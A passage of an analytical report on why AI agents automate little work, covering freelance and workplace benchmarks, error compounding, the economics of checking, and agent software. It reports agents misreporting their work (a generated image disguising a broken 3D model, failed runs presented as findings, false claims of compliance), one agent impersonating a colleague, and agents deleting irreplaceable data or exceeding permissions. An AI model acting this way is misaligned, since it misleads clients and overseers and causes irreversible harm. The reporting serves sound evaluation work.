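The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives another figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, and explains that the evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. Both percentages correspond to 35 successes, while 15.8% corresponds to 38 out of 240. The most likely explanation is that the evaluators later judged the remaining 22 projects and passed three of them.

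The best score has since reached 41.3%, or 99 projects. This does not refute Patel, because the index measures only work that needs no learning on the job. The freelancers supplied the brief and files for each project, and the researchers checked that these were enough to complete it. Even a score of 100% would therefore leave open whether a model could learn on the job at a company.

### What changed between rounds

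For the July round, the testers put Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the companies' coding agents, and added a tool for operating programs by taking screenshots, clicking and typing. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and, when needed, a powerful graphics chip. The testers also introduced the loop with the critical second agent, described earlier.

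Opus 4.8 scored twice as high as Opus 4.6, but the two ran in different software. The July round tested only the three new models, so there is no score for Opus 4.6 in the new set-up to show how much of the improvement came from the model. Scores within the July round are easier to compare. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both ran in Claude Code with a critic, and Fable 5 scored almost twice as high. Its budget was larger, $150 per project instead of $50, but mainly because it costs more per unit of text, so most of the difference in scores is probably due to the model.

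A budget cap of $150 is not far below $200, the median cost of a project done by a person. Agents usually spent less than the cap, but a client whose agent fails has paid for the attempt and still needs a freelancer.

### Failures, working hours and AI judges

According to Scale AI, the few successes in the first round were mostly sound effects, logos and other creative pieces that an agent can make from scratch, along with some reports. Agents failed at complicated editing and at following a precise brief with many steps. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues reported that the work was below professional standard in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete or malformed in another 35.7%.

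By July the failures were subtler. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with the emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut, plus realistic renders in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude on close inspection. For a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 made an untextured, misshapen 3D model, but it also handed in an attractive picture from an image generator that might have persuaded a client who looked only at the picture to pay.

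The Center for AI Safety also checked whether the projects that took people longest were the hardest for AI. "Time horizons", a popular way of summarising a model's ability as the length of human task it can reliably complete, assume that they are. This holds reasonably well in programming, but on the freelance projects success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human hours increased. Models could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which are quick jobs for a skilled person, yet they took only minutes to finish some digital art and code that would take a person hours.

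Each model had between 15 and 38 successes, spread over several groups of projects, so the test could easily have missed a modest trend, though it would probably have detected a steep one. The finding means forecasters can't infer from models' current ability to handle day-long programming tasks that they will handle a day of bookkeeping, or even an hour of it.

The testers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. They tuned it on four earlier models until its overall pass rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, but it then passed far too much of the newer models' work.

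| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models (used for tuning) | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking relative progress. The Center for AI Safety attributes the inflated scores to the judge's weaknesses. To catch the faked bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the proper program and look at the geometry, and current agents are worst at operating such programs. The critic in the agents' own software presumably has the same weakness. Tests that rely on AI graders may therefore inflate scores most for the newest models, whose work looks finished at a glance.

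Models are also quickly getting better at operating computers. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### A research group tests its own work

Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's tasks resemble employment more closely than freelance commissions do. In the first test, in February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents a set of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. He described the approach in *How close is AI to taking my job*. He forecast that this result would change by the end of the decade.

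The October version had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each had one attempt at every task, with no human help. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about the same context a new employee would get.

The 65% that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored is an average share of the rubric, Epoch's list of what finished work should include, not the share of tasks with usable results. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work had an employee submitted it, and a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. The missing 35% may also be the harder part. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

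GPT-6 Astra failed in a way that would worry employers when it had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher might make the same set-up mistake but would probably notice that blank answers were suspicious.

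Another failure bears directly on Patel's argument because it involved a small case of learning on the job. Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's house style, working from many examples. It crammed in so much information that it obscured the chart's point, while an Epoch designer drew something clean and simple. The model already had the material it needed, so software that supplied more context would probably not have helped much.

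Yet Epoch now partly automates one task, basic chart-making, in its daily work. It dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. This implies that somebody still checks the charts, which makes it augmentation. But as far as Hong and colleagues report, nobody had to train a model on Epoch's charts in particular. A general release was good enough, which Patel's account makes less likely for tasks specific to one workplace.

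The case also shows how steady improvement can produce sudden automation. A chart that is 60% or 90% right still goes back to a designer, so nothing changes while quality improves. Once the charts are good enough, the company gives the task to the model within weeks.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included the two models that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from other benchmarks.

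Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small and unusual sample. The rules were also stricter than they would be for a newcomer, who can ask a colleague what a graphic is for and try again after getting comments. The results are therefore a fair measure of whether Epoch could leave these tasks to a model unattended, but a less fair measure of whether a model could do them as part of a team.

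### Exams for professional work

Some larger tests cover many professions. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,490 task instances in 55 fields based on the US government's classification of occupations. More than 250 industry experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. Each task has to be a whole piece of work. Applying a colour filter to a film clip is too small, but moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race qualifies, because it requires tracking the animal, cutting it out, compositing it into the new footage and matching the colours.

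The agent works on a virtual computer with the usual professional software, and a program scores the result against the expert's version or set criteria. Across the mainstream combinations of model and agent software, agents fully passed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. The strongest combination, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed under 10% of those and under 50% of the easiest. The same combination scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. These figures date from June, so they probably understate what today's models can do.

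Sun and colleagues argue that the gap between AI's test results and its economic effect is "largely an evaluation problem". They think progress speeds up once a field has a widely used test with checkable answers, as it did in image recognition with the ImageNet dataset. Finance, law, electrical engineering and manufacturing have lacked such tests, and even 16 major earlier benchmarks together leave 13 of the 55 fields uncovered. The argument fits Patel's account of how models acquire skills, because models can practise on tasks that a program can score. But Sun and colleagues think better tests can open up whole professions to AI, while Patel doubts that exercises can cover even a single job.

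Agents also struggled to meet professional standards in other tests from 2026. *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, June 2026) reported that they rarely did so on a new benchmark from Scale AI. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on tax work, where errors are expensive. It gives them 50 professional assignments with 1,789 files, and they have to search the client's records and spot issues the client has overlooked. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. Surge sells training data to AI developers, so it has some interest in showing that models need more training.

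The latest result is more favourable to the models. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays. Their responsibilities changed during the day, and they had to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 other models stayed below 20%. If only the best one or two models can manage a working day, many firms that judged AI by an older or cheaper model will have correctly concluded that it could not do the job. However, a simulated office is tidier than a real one, because its designers had to decide in advance what counts as a completed day.

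### Why benchmark scores run ahead of work

Models do much better on OpenAI's GDPval than on any of these tests. Its tasks come from many professions, each prompt comes with the material the model needs, and industry experts judge the results. Mazeika and colleagues describe models as near human parity on the kinds of task it covers, such as writing, web research and administration. GPT-5.2 was on a par with the experts on GDPval around the start of 2026, but it scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

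Models' results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably differ because of the kind of work. Context can't explain the difference, because both benchmarks supply the brief and the files. GDPval leans towards text and documents, which models handle best, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects end in a 3D model, video or audio. The freelance projects are also whole commissions, and they took people more than twice as long on average as the tasks in earlier benchmarks. Context probably explains more of the difference between GDPval and Epoch's tests, where a model had to gather much of what it needed from a workspace.

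| Test | Work | Material | What the score counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks common to many professions | Comes with the prompt | Comparison with an expert's work | On a par with experts (GPT-5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | Brief and files | Projects at least as good as the professional's | 41.3% |
| Epoch's staff tasks | 11 tasks of a research group | New employee's workspace | Average share of the rubric met | 65% |
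| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tasks | Experts' past projects in 55 fields | Description and input files | Tasks passed in full | Under 10% (GPT-5.5) |
| DAYJOB: Tax | 50 tax assignments | Client records to search | Attempts that meet 95% of the rubric | 10.8% |
| ORGWorld | Nine-hour workdays | Changes during the day | Days completed | 69.6% |

The results depend heavily on what a test counts. For the same work, the average share of rubric points a model earns will be higher than the share of tasks on which it passes a strict threshold. Epoch's 65% and Surge's 10.8% may therefore come from models of similar ability.

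Testers also choose tasks that they can grade. Sun and colleagues reject "design an RPG game with monsters" as a task because there is no correct answer to compare the result with, but they accept faithfully reproducing a particular existing game. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to people and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's place in search results. These rules are sensible for a test, but people in an ordinary company spend much of their time finding out what somebody wants, or waiting to see whether an idea works and then changing it.

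Some exclusions count against the models. The Remote Labor Index also omits back-end programming, which is among the things AI does best, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their web platform. The index does include some work that few companies need much of, such as designing engagement rings. For a firm whose staff mostly write, calculate and look things up, GDPval may be a better guide to the tasks themselves, though someone at the firm still has to assemble the material first.

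Training to the test is harder to measure from outside. Testers try to prevent it by keeping most tasks secret. Mazeika and colleagues released 10 of their 240 projects, and Sun and colleagues released about a tenth of theirs and plan to rotate the rest. Secrecy stops a model from memorising answers, but developers can still buy practice environments that resemble the test. Training in these environments is not cheating, and a model drilled on spreadsheets does get better at spreadsheets. But the score misleads readers if they take it as a sign of general competence and expect the model to do equally well at related work it has not been drilled on.

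Even on the stricter tests, the best agent now completes 41.3% of freelance projects to a professional's standard, while firms have fully automated perhaps 1% of their work. The models' limitations alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. A firm also can't simply give an AI the 41.3% of projects it would complete successfully, because the firm doesn't know beforehand which ones those are. The evaluators found out only by comparing each finished project with one that a professional had already made.

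## Errors, checking and approval

A firm can't tell in advance which of an agent's results are good, so someone usually has to check them all, even if the agent is right 90% of the time. The time spent checking reduces the savings from using the agent. A mostly correct agent can therefore save a firm money without replacing anyone. How much work it takes over depends on how much its errors cost the firm and how hard they are to catch.

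### Errors over many steps

Settling an invoice dispute might take an agent 20 steps, from opening the contract to issuing the credit. In the simplest model, every step has to succeed and the steps fail independently, so an agent that gets each step right with probability q finishes n steps with probability qⁿ. At 95% per step, the whole task succeeds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a fifth lets the agent take on tasks with about five times as many steps at roughly the same odds, since at 99% per step it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time.

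The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, counted in the time a person would need, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Ord calculated that the task length for 80% success would be about a third of the length for 50%. Many employers want more than 80%. On the same formula, an agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes.

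Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reviews later analyses, which found that the risk falls as a task goes on. That helps with long tasks but makes short ones less safe. With a curve from the middle of the range those analyses found for leading models, the nine minutes shrink to about two. The data can't show which curve is right, though. Any collection of tasks mixes easy and hard ones, and the long tasks that agents complete are mostly easy, so the risk can seem to fall with length even if it is constant within every task.

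Direct tests are also inconclusive. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths. One model, Qwen3 30B, solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22.2%, which the paper attributes to agents persisting in a mistake once they have made it. However, the average for all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the same calculation predicts a fall to 34%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption. It suggests that runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly, for reasons researchers can't yet predict.

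### What recovery changes

The formula also assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but a person who opens the wrong contract usually notices and opens the right one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 agent runs on programming, computer-terminal and bioinformatics tasks, in which people had marked the first mistake. After that mistake, agents still solved the task 30.5% of the time. If the agent with 95% success per step recovered that often, its success rate over 20 steps would rise from 36% to about 55%.

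Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended heavily on the feedback they got. Programming agents often missed their own mistakes, but feedback from the software helped them recover. Terminal agents noticed more of their mistakes but still got stuck because they had less feedback to work with. Agents probably recover less often in much office work than in programming, because a mistake such as posting a credit to the wrong supplier produces no error message. Errors also spread, and in these runs a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong.

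Agents can also fail to use evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents do act on such evidence.

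Software can compensate for errors by repeating steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle in over a million steps by having a model attempt each step several times and vote on the answer. In the 20-step example, taking the majority of three attempts at every step would raise the success rate from 36% to 86%, provided the attempts don't share the same mistakes. Voting suits the puzzle because each step has one right move. It wouldn't work for a letter to an angry supplier, because every draft would be different.

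### When a check pays for itself

Some errors will get through, and a firm has to decide what to do about them. Let p be the probability that the agent does a task correctly and c the cost of running it. The firm can pay a person to check each result, at cost v, and to redo each failure, at cost R. If nobody checks, each error costs the firm L, which may include refunds, repair work and lost customers. The average costs per task are

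unchecked use = c + (1 − p)L

checked use = c + v + (1 − p)R

In an invented example, running the agent costs $5, checking its work $30, redoing the task $100 and an undetected error $500. A person can do the whole task for $100. Suppose the agent succeeds 65% of the time, the same number as Epoch's rubric score. Using the agent without a check then costs an average of $5 + 0.35 × $500 = $180 a task, and using it with a check costs $5 + $30 + 0.35 × $100 = $70. Compared with using a person, the firm saves $30 a task with the check and loses $80 without it.

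Unchecked use becomes the cheaper of the two when the expected saving from catching errors, (1 − p)(L − R), falls below the cost of the check. That happens when

p > 1 − v / (L − R)

which in the example is 1 − 30/400, or 0.925.

| Agent's success rate | Cheapest arrangement | Human work per task |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | A person does the task | $100 |
| 35% to 92.5% | The agent does it and a person checks | Falls from $95 to $37.50 |
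| Above 92.5% | The agent does it unchecked | None |

Full automation of this task therefore happens in one jump, much as Epoch's switch to AI for basic charts did. The agent saves the firm more money as its success rate rises from 35% to 92.5%, but the last $37.50 of human work disappears all at once when the rate passes 92.5%. Tasks have different thresholds, so a firm with hundreds of tasks would see many small jumps, and national figures could rise quite smoothly.

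The success rate at which a firm should stop checking an agent's work depends heavily on the cost of an error. If an undetected error costs $5,000, that rate is 99.4%. If it costs $130 or less, checking never saves money, and the firm should use the agent unchecked as soon as doing so costs less than the $100 for a person. Software that makes work easier to review can save money and also keep people reviewing for longer. If a check costs $10, the cost of checked use at a 65% success rate falls from $70 to $50, but the success rate needed to drop the check rises from 92.5% to 97.5%.

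### Checks that miss errors

The calculation assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only a share d, each missed error still costs L, and checked use costs c + v + (1 − p)(dR + (1 − d)L). With d at 0.8 and the agent at 65%, that is $98, only $2 less than giving the task to a person. Checked use is then the cheapest option only at success rates between about 64% and 90.6%, instead of between 35% and 92.5%. The upper limit, above which dropping the check is cheaper, falls because a poor check is worth less. The example also assumes that people make no errors. If a person made an undetected $500 error in 3% of tasks, their work would cost $115 per task.

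A reviewer who checks only the result can approve work that caused serious damage. Rahman and colleagues found runs that counted as solved although the agent had done irreversible harm. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks.

AI models are not yet good substitutes for human checkers. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, the best found it in 26.8% of programming runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. The models were better at telling whether a run had failed, but some raised too many false alarms and others missed failures. Scout, a much smaller model the researchers trained on human labels, located mistakes better than any of the six. When Scout chose among several attempts, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks, but only from 50.1% to 53.2% in bioinformatics.

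A firm also has to estimate p, the agent's accuracy, before it can act on it. To be 95% confident that p is above 92.5%, it needs 39 correct results in a row. For a threshold of 99.4%, it needs nearly 500. A company with 20 such disputes a month would need two months of checking for the first threshold and about two years for the second, and by then it would probably have switched to another model. Adoption may look slow partly because firms are sensibly collecting this evidence, which will take smaller firms longer because they have fewer cases.

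### One check for several steps

Firms can also spend less time on checking by having AI do a chain of steps and checking only the last. The economists Mert Demirer, John Horton, Nicole Immorlica and two co-authors model such a chain in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, the AI repeats the whole chain if the output is wrong, so the expected human time is the time it takes to check the last step once, divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

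Their example has three steps, with times that can be read as minutes:

| Step | Time for a person | Time to instruct AI and check one attempt | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm decides step by step, a person should do the first two steps, because AI would take more human time, 26.3 minutes on the first (25 ÷ 0.95) and 11.7 on the second (3.5 ÷ 0.3). AI should do the third, and the total is 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, the total is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The chain fails about three times in four, but each failure uses up only a four-minute check. AI should therefore do the second step even though a person is better at it, because if a person did it, the chain would break and the first step would take 25 minutes on its own.

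The result depends on the last check revealing earlier mistakes at no extra cost. That is doubtful for a report built on the wrong sales data, because the report may look fine. The economists note that the logic still holds if each added step slightly raises the cost of checking, as long as the increase is less than the cost of doing that step separately.

In a second example, the time saved rises unevenly as AI improves. A person needs 14 minutes for two steps, one hard for AI and one easy. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the firm uses no AI below 0.5, so improvements that stay below that level save no time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step. Above that, AI does both steps in a chain. Raising quality from 0.5 to 0.9 saves 3.6 minutes, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 saves another 6.4.

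The economists call every step in a chain except the last "automated". But in their model a person always checks each chain's output, so a task that consists of one chain is augmented. A firm would drop that check too if the condition for unchecked use were met.

To test the model, the economists looked at where people used Claude within 872 occupations and 525 documented business processes. AI-assisted steps sat next to each other more often than they would by chance, but the chains were short, averaging 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. After they accounted for the type of work, a step was about four to six percentage points more likely to involve AI if the step next to it did. Firms used AI less where suitable steps were scattered, but the evidence for this comes only from the business processes. In the occupations the effect was too small to distinguish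 from zero, perhaps because a language model had guessed the order of the steps. The short chains suggest that people were checking AI's work after almost every step, though the usage data are from 2025 and chains may well be longer now.

### Weak links

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production of this kind. Its name refers to the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product passes through n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Leaving out capital, expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, so poor work on one task lowers the value of good work on all the others.

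The best firms therefore lose most from a mediocre machine. Suppose a product passes through ten tasks and every worker has a skill of 0.99. The product keeps 90.4% of its value. Replacing one worker with a machine of skill 0.90 cuts that to 82.2%, a loss of 8.2 points. If the other nine workers have a skill of 0.90 and the same machine replaces the 0.99 worker, the loss is only 3.5 points. So a law firm with demanding clients may have good reason to reject an agent that suits a cheaper competitor.

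Kremer also considered production in stages, where workers can catch a mistake before anyone spends more effort on the item. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he added the face and hands if their work was acceptable. The most reliable workers belong at the end of such a process, since mistakes there ruin more valuable work. This suggests giving AI the early steps and people the late ones, which is also when a chain of tasks is checked.

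Kremer's assumption that two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one fits AI less well. Software can run the same agent ten times for little money and keep the best result, as Scout does, so quantity can replace quality wherever people or software can easily tell which results are better.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) also accounts for the worker's time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. The gain from automating one task therefore depends on which others the firm has automated, and the firm may profit most by automating several together or none. Like the chain model, this model predicts that automation will come in jumps even if machines improve gradually. It also implies that workers' income can rise while the firm automates only part of their work, because the remaining tasks become more valuable.

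Models of economic growth apply the same idea to whole economies. Suppose an office handles a claim in ten steps of ten minutes each. If machines make nine of the steps instant, output per worker rises tenfold, and faster machines can't raise it further. If each claim also needs a ten-minute check, output rises only fivefold. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) in American business would have grown 87% less after 1950 if no further tasks had been automated. But if AI continues the historical pattern, their model predicts economic growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075, because the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. These figures are preliminary, and the one for 2075 comes from a simulation. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite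 a rival model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

The growth models explain why extensive automation might raise output only modestly, but not why firms have automated so little, since an economy held back by a few weak links could still have automated most of its tasks. Kremer's version helps more because it gives firms a reason to keep a nearly adequate machine out of a valuable process.

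### Approval and liability

In software, some firms already let agents change live systems without a person's approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents at organisations with autonomous agents, the share who said they allowed some changes on the basis of automated tests alone, or were working towards this within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

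The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with such agents. Both samples were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered each time. August's group included more people with the final say on buying AI, but the share also fell among them, from 88% to 61%. Plumb sees a real shift within the surveyed organisations, but firms rarely rewrite approval rules in a month, so some of the drop probably comes from differences in who answered. The level in August is more informative than the change. Only 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

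Plumb also reports that 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers during the previous year. This share can be high even if each feature rarely fails. A firm that releases 50 features a year, each with a 2% chance of such a failure, has a 64% chance of at least one. Still, these failures show why managers keep a person in the process. When asked which kind of spending on reliability would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review, the most common answer, and 21% chose automated testing.

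How much an error costs the firm also depends on who is liable for it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger a little over C$800 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. Software suppliers commonly cap their own liability by contract, so a firm that uses an agent can rarely recover the whole loss from the supplier.

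Some losses fall on others, such as customers who don't notice they were overcharged. If the firm in the example bore only $250 of each $500 error, it would stop checking at a success rate of 80% instead of 92.5%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, so firms will deploy agents unchecked and hidden risks will build up. In the cost condition, cheaper agents alone don't lower the threshold, because c is the same with or without a check, but more expensive checks do. Doubling the price of a check to $60 lowers the threshold to 85%, and long, complicated output takes longer to check. Even at Anthropic, staff can't read everything their agents produce.

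### Why the price of AI matters little

The running cost affects only whether an agent is cheaper than a person, and its effect is usually small. In the example, halving it from $5 to $2.50 lowers the cost of checked use from $70 to $67.50. Cost also had a small effect on use among Anthropic's business customers. In data from August 2025, Appel and colleagues found that AI use was 0.29% lower for tasks that cost 1% more to run, after adjusting for the kind of work. A 10% price cut would thus raise use by only about 3%. Without that adjustment, businesses used AI more for the expensive tasks, probably because it was most valuable for them.

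Appel and colleagues call the estimate preliminary. It compares different tasks at a single point in time, so it can't show what happens when the price falls for all of them, and it covers only firms that had already decided to use the model. Price may also matter more for agents that run for hours, as in the freelance tests, because their running costs can leave little money for checking their work.

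### Which explanation checking belongs to

Checking depends on the model, the software and the firm. The success rate depends mainly on the model. How much work a check takes depends largely on the software, for instance on whether a clerk sees the contract clause next to the proposed credit. The harm from an error depends on the firm's customers and contracts, but software can limit it too, for example through a permission that caps the credit an agent may issue.

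Which gap keeps a firm from automating a task depends on what would have to change before the firm could stop checking the results. In the example, an agent with a 65% success rate would need the cost of an undetected error to fall from $500 to about $186. Few firms could arrange that, so the obstacle is the model gap. At 90%, a limit that brought the cost of an undetected error below $400 would be enough, and if nobody has built one, the obstacle is the application-layer gap. At 95%, a firm that still checks every result wastes $10 a task. If it does so only because it has not measured the agent or changed its approval rules, the obstacle is the diffusion gap.

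The simplest way to handle the cost of checking in the three-share formula is to count it as part of the standard that a model must meet. Doing so would treat the model as the obstacle in all these cases, which is mostly right for long projects. With checking, an agent that succeeded 41.3% of the time, like the best one on the freelance projects, would cost the firm in the example $94 a task, compared with $100 for a person. For short, routine tasks that models already get right more than 90% of the time, the software and the firm's own rules are more likely to be the obstacles.

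## The software between a model and a company's work

Even if a model gets a routine task right more than 90% of the time, it saves no work until software gives it the task and lets it act on the answer. Much of the work in even a small task, such as handling an invoice dispute, happens outside the model.

### One disputed invoice

Suppose a supplier bills a manufacturer $4,800 for 100 valves at $48 each. The contract price is $45, and the warehouse rejected four valves as faulty. The manufacturer owes 96 × $45, or $4,320, so it should get a $480 credit.

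To automate a task, a company needs software that starts the model when there is work to do. For invoice disputes, accounting software can compare each incoming invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's receipt, and start an agent when they don't match. Without that trigger, a clerk has to notice each mismatch and type the case into a chat window, so even a flawless model would only help with the work, not automate it. Software for this kind of work already exists. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists more than 140 business agents, including one that settles invoice disputes and others that read invoices, match them with orders and look for fraud.

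The agent then needs the contract, the receipt and any email in which a buyer agreed to a higher price. These are often in a document store, a warehouse system and somebody's mailbox. A model that sees only the invoice will find nothing wrong with it, because 100 × $48 is $4,800. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of finance agents, an agent built into the accounting system Dynamics 365 Finance scored highest for depth of answers (0.69) because it read balances and payment status straight from the accounts. But the test compares finished products, which may run on different models, so the lead doesn't measure the value of access alone.

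The company's written rules may also be out of date. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' mistakes to their causes, describes an agent handling a $45,000 invoice. The written procedure let the agent process anything under $50,000 in the standard way, but a newer policy required the procurement department to review invoices above $25,000. The supplier's record was flagged for that review, and the purchase order listed the procurement approval as pending, but the agent acted on neither. An experienced clerk would probably have heard about the new limit or asked about the flag.

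The agent has to change the accounts to issue the credit. Without permission to do that, it can only tell a clerk what to enter. If it has a clerk's full access, a mistake or a fake email with new bank details could cost the company far more than $480. A sensible permission lets this agent issue credits of up to $500 and gives it no access to bank details. Firms can't yet trust models to stay within such limits on their own. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 555 business tasks and counted a task as a success only if the agent passed every check, including any on what it was allowed to do and which records it had to leave alone. Success rates ranged from 64% to 84%.

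The system also has to check the result. In one task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), an agent matches six supplier invoices with orders and receipts and posts only those that agree. While it works, the testers correct a receipt to account for rejected goods, so one invoice stops matching. The first posting returns "submitted", and only the ledger shows whether it went through. An agent that relies on that message may report a job as done when it isn't. In the valve dispute, a few lines of ordinary code could recalculate 96 × $45 and read the credit back from the ledger.

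A model retains nothing between runs unless software stores it, so the system must record the credit and the reasons for it. Otherwise a second reminder from the supplier could produce a second credit. *AGIBenchmark* includes a similar test, in which the agent must not touch an expense report that the company has already reimbursed. Auditors also need the record of the credit, because nobody watched the agent work.

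Finally, if the email about the higher price is ambiguous, the case should go to a named person, along with the documents and the open question. Otherwise, the agent has to guess or leave the case unfinished. Agents are often bad at knowing when to ask. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) tested customer-support agents on 668 tickets, using companies' scattered documents and internal chats. The main bottlenecks were that agents guessed instead of asking, answered when the documentation had gaps, and took irreversible actions without confirming them first. Finding the right document was a smaller problem.

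### Context as the scarce input

Of all these parts, the contracts, emails and unwritten rules are probably the hardest to supply, and Anthropic's records of business use are consistent with this. Appel and colleagues compared the amount of text businesses sent to Claude for each task with the amount they got back. Complex tasks, such as designing experiments, had long outputs and tended to have long inputs. Across tasks, a 1% longer input went with an output only 0.38% longer, so a task with twice the input had about 30% more output (2^0.38 = 1.30). Customers pay for the text they send, so they have a reason to send only what the task needs.

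Appel and colleagues conclude that limited access to information may hold back complex uses more than the models' limited ability does. In their example, a model rewriting part of a large program can read all the code in one place, but a model planning how to sell to an important customer would also need knowledge that the account managers have never written down.

The evidence is indirect because the data cover only uses that businesses were already running in August 2025, not those they gave up for lack of context. Output length is also a rough measure of complexity, and models may simply make poor use of long inputs, as Appel and colleagues acknowledge. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 44% of the traffic. A shortage of context would explain this share, since programmers keep their context in one place, but models are also unusually good at code.

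*HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested whether agents follow company rules when given the full context. Agents worked in 65 simulated companies, each with an expert-written handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and programs checked whether they did what the handbook required and avoided what it prohibited. The best system passed 36.2% of trials, and most leading ones passed fewer than 25%. Agents followed requests that conflicted with policy, skipped checks, lost details over long tasks, or reported that they had complied when they hadn't. So some failures in companies that seem to come from missing context are caused by the model, since these agents had the rules and still broke them.

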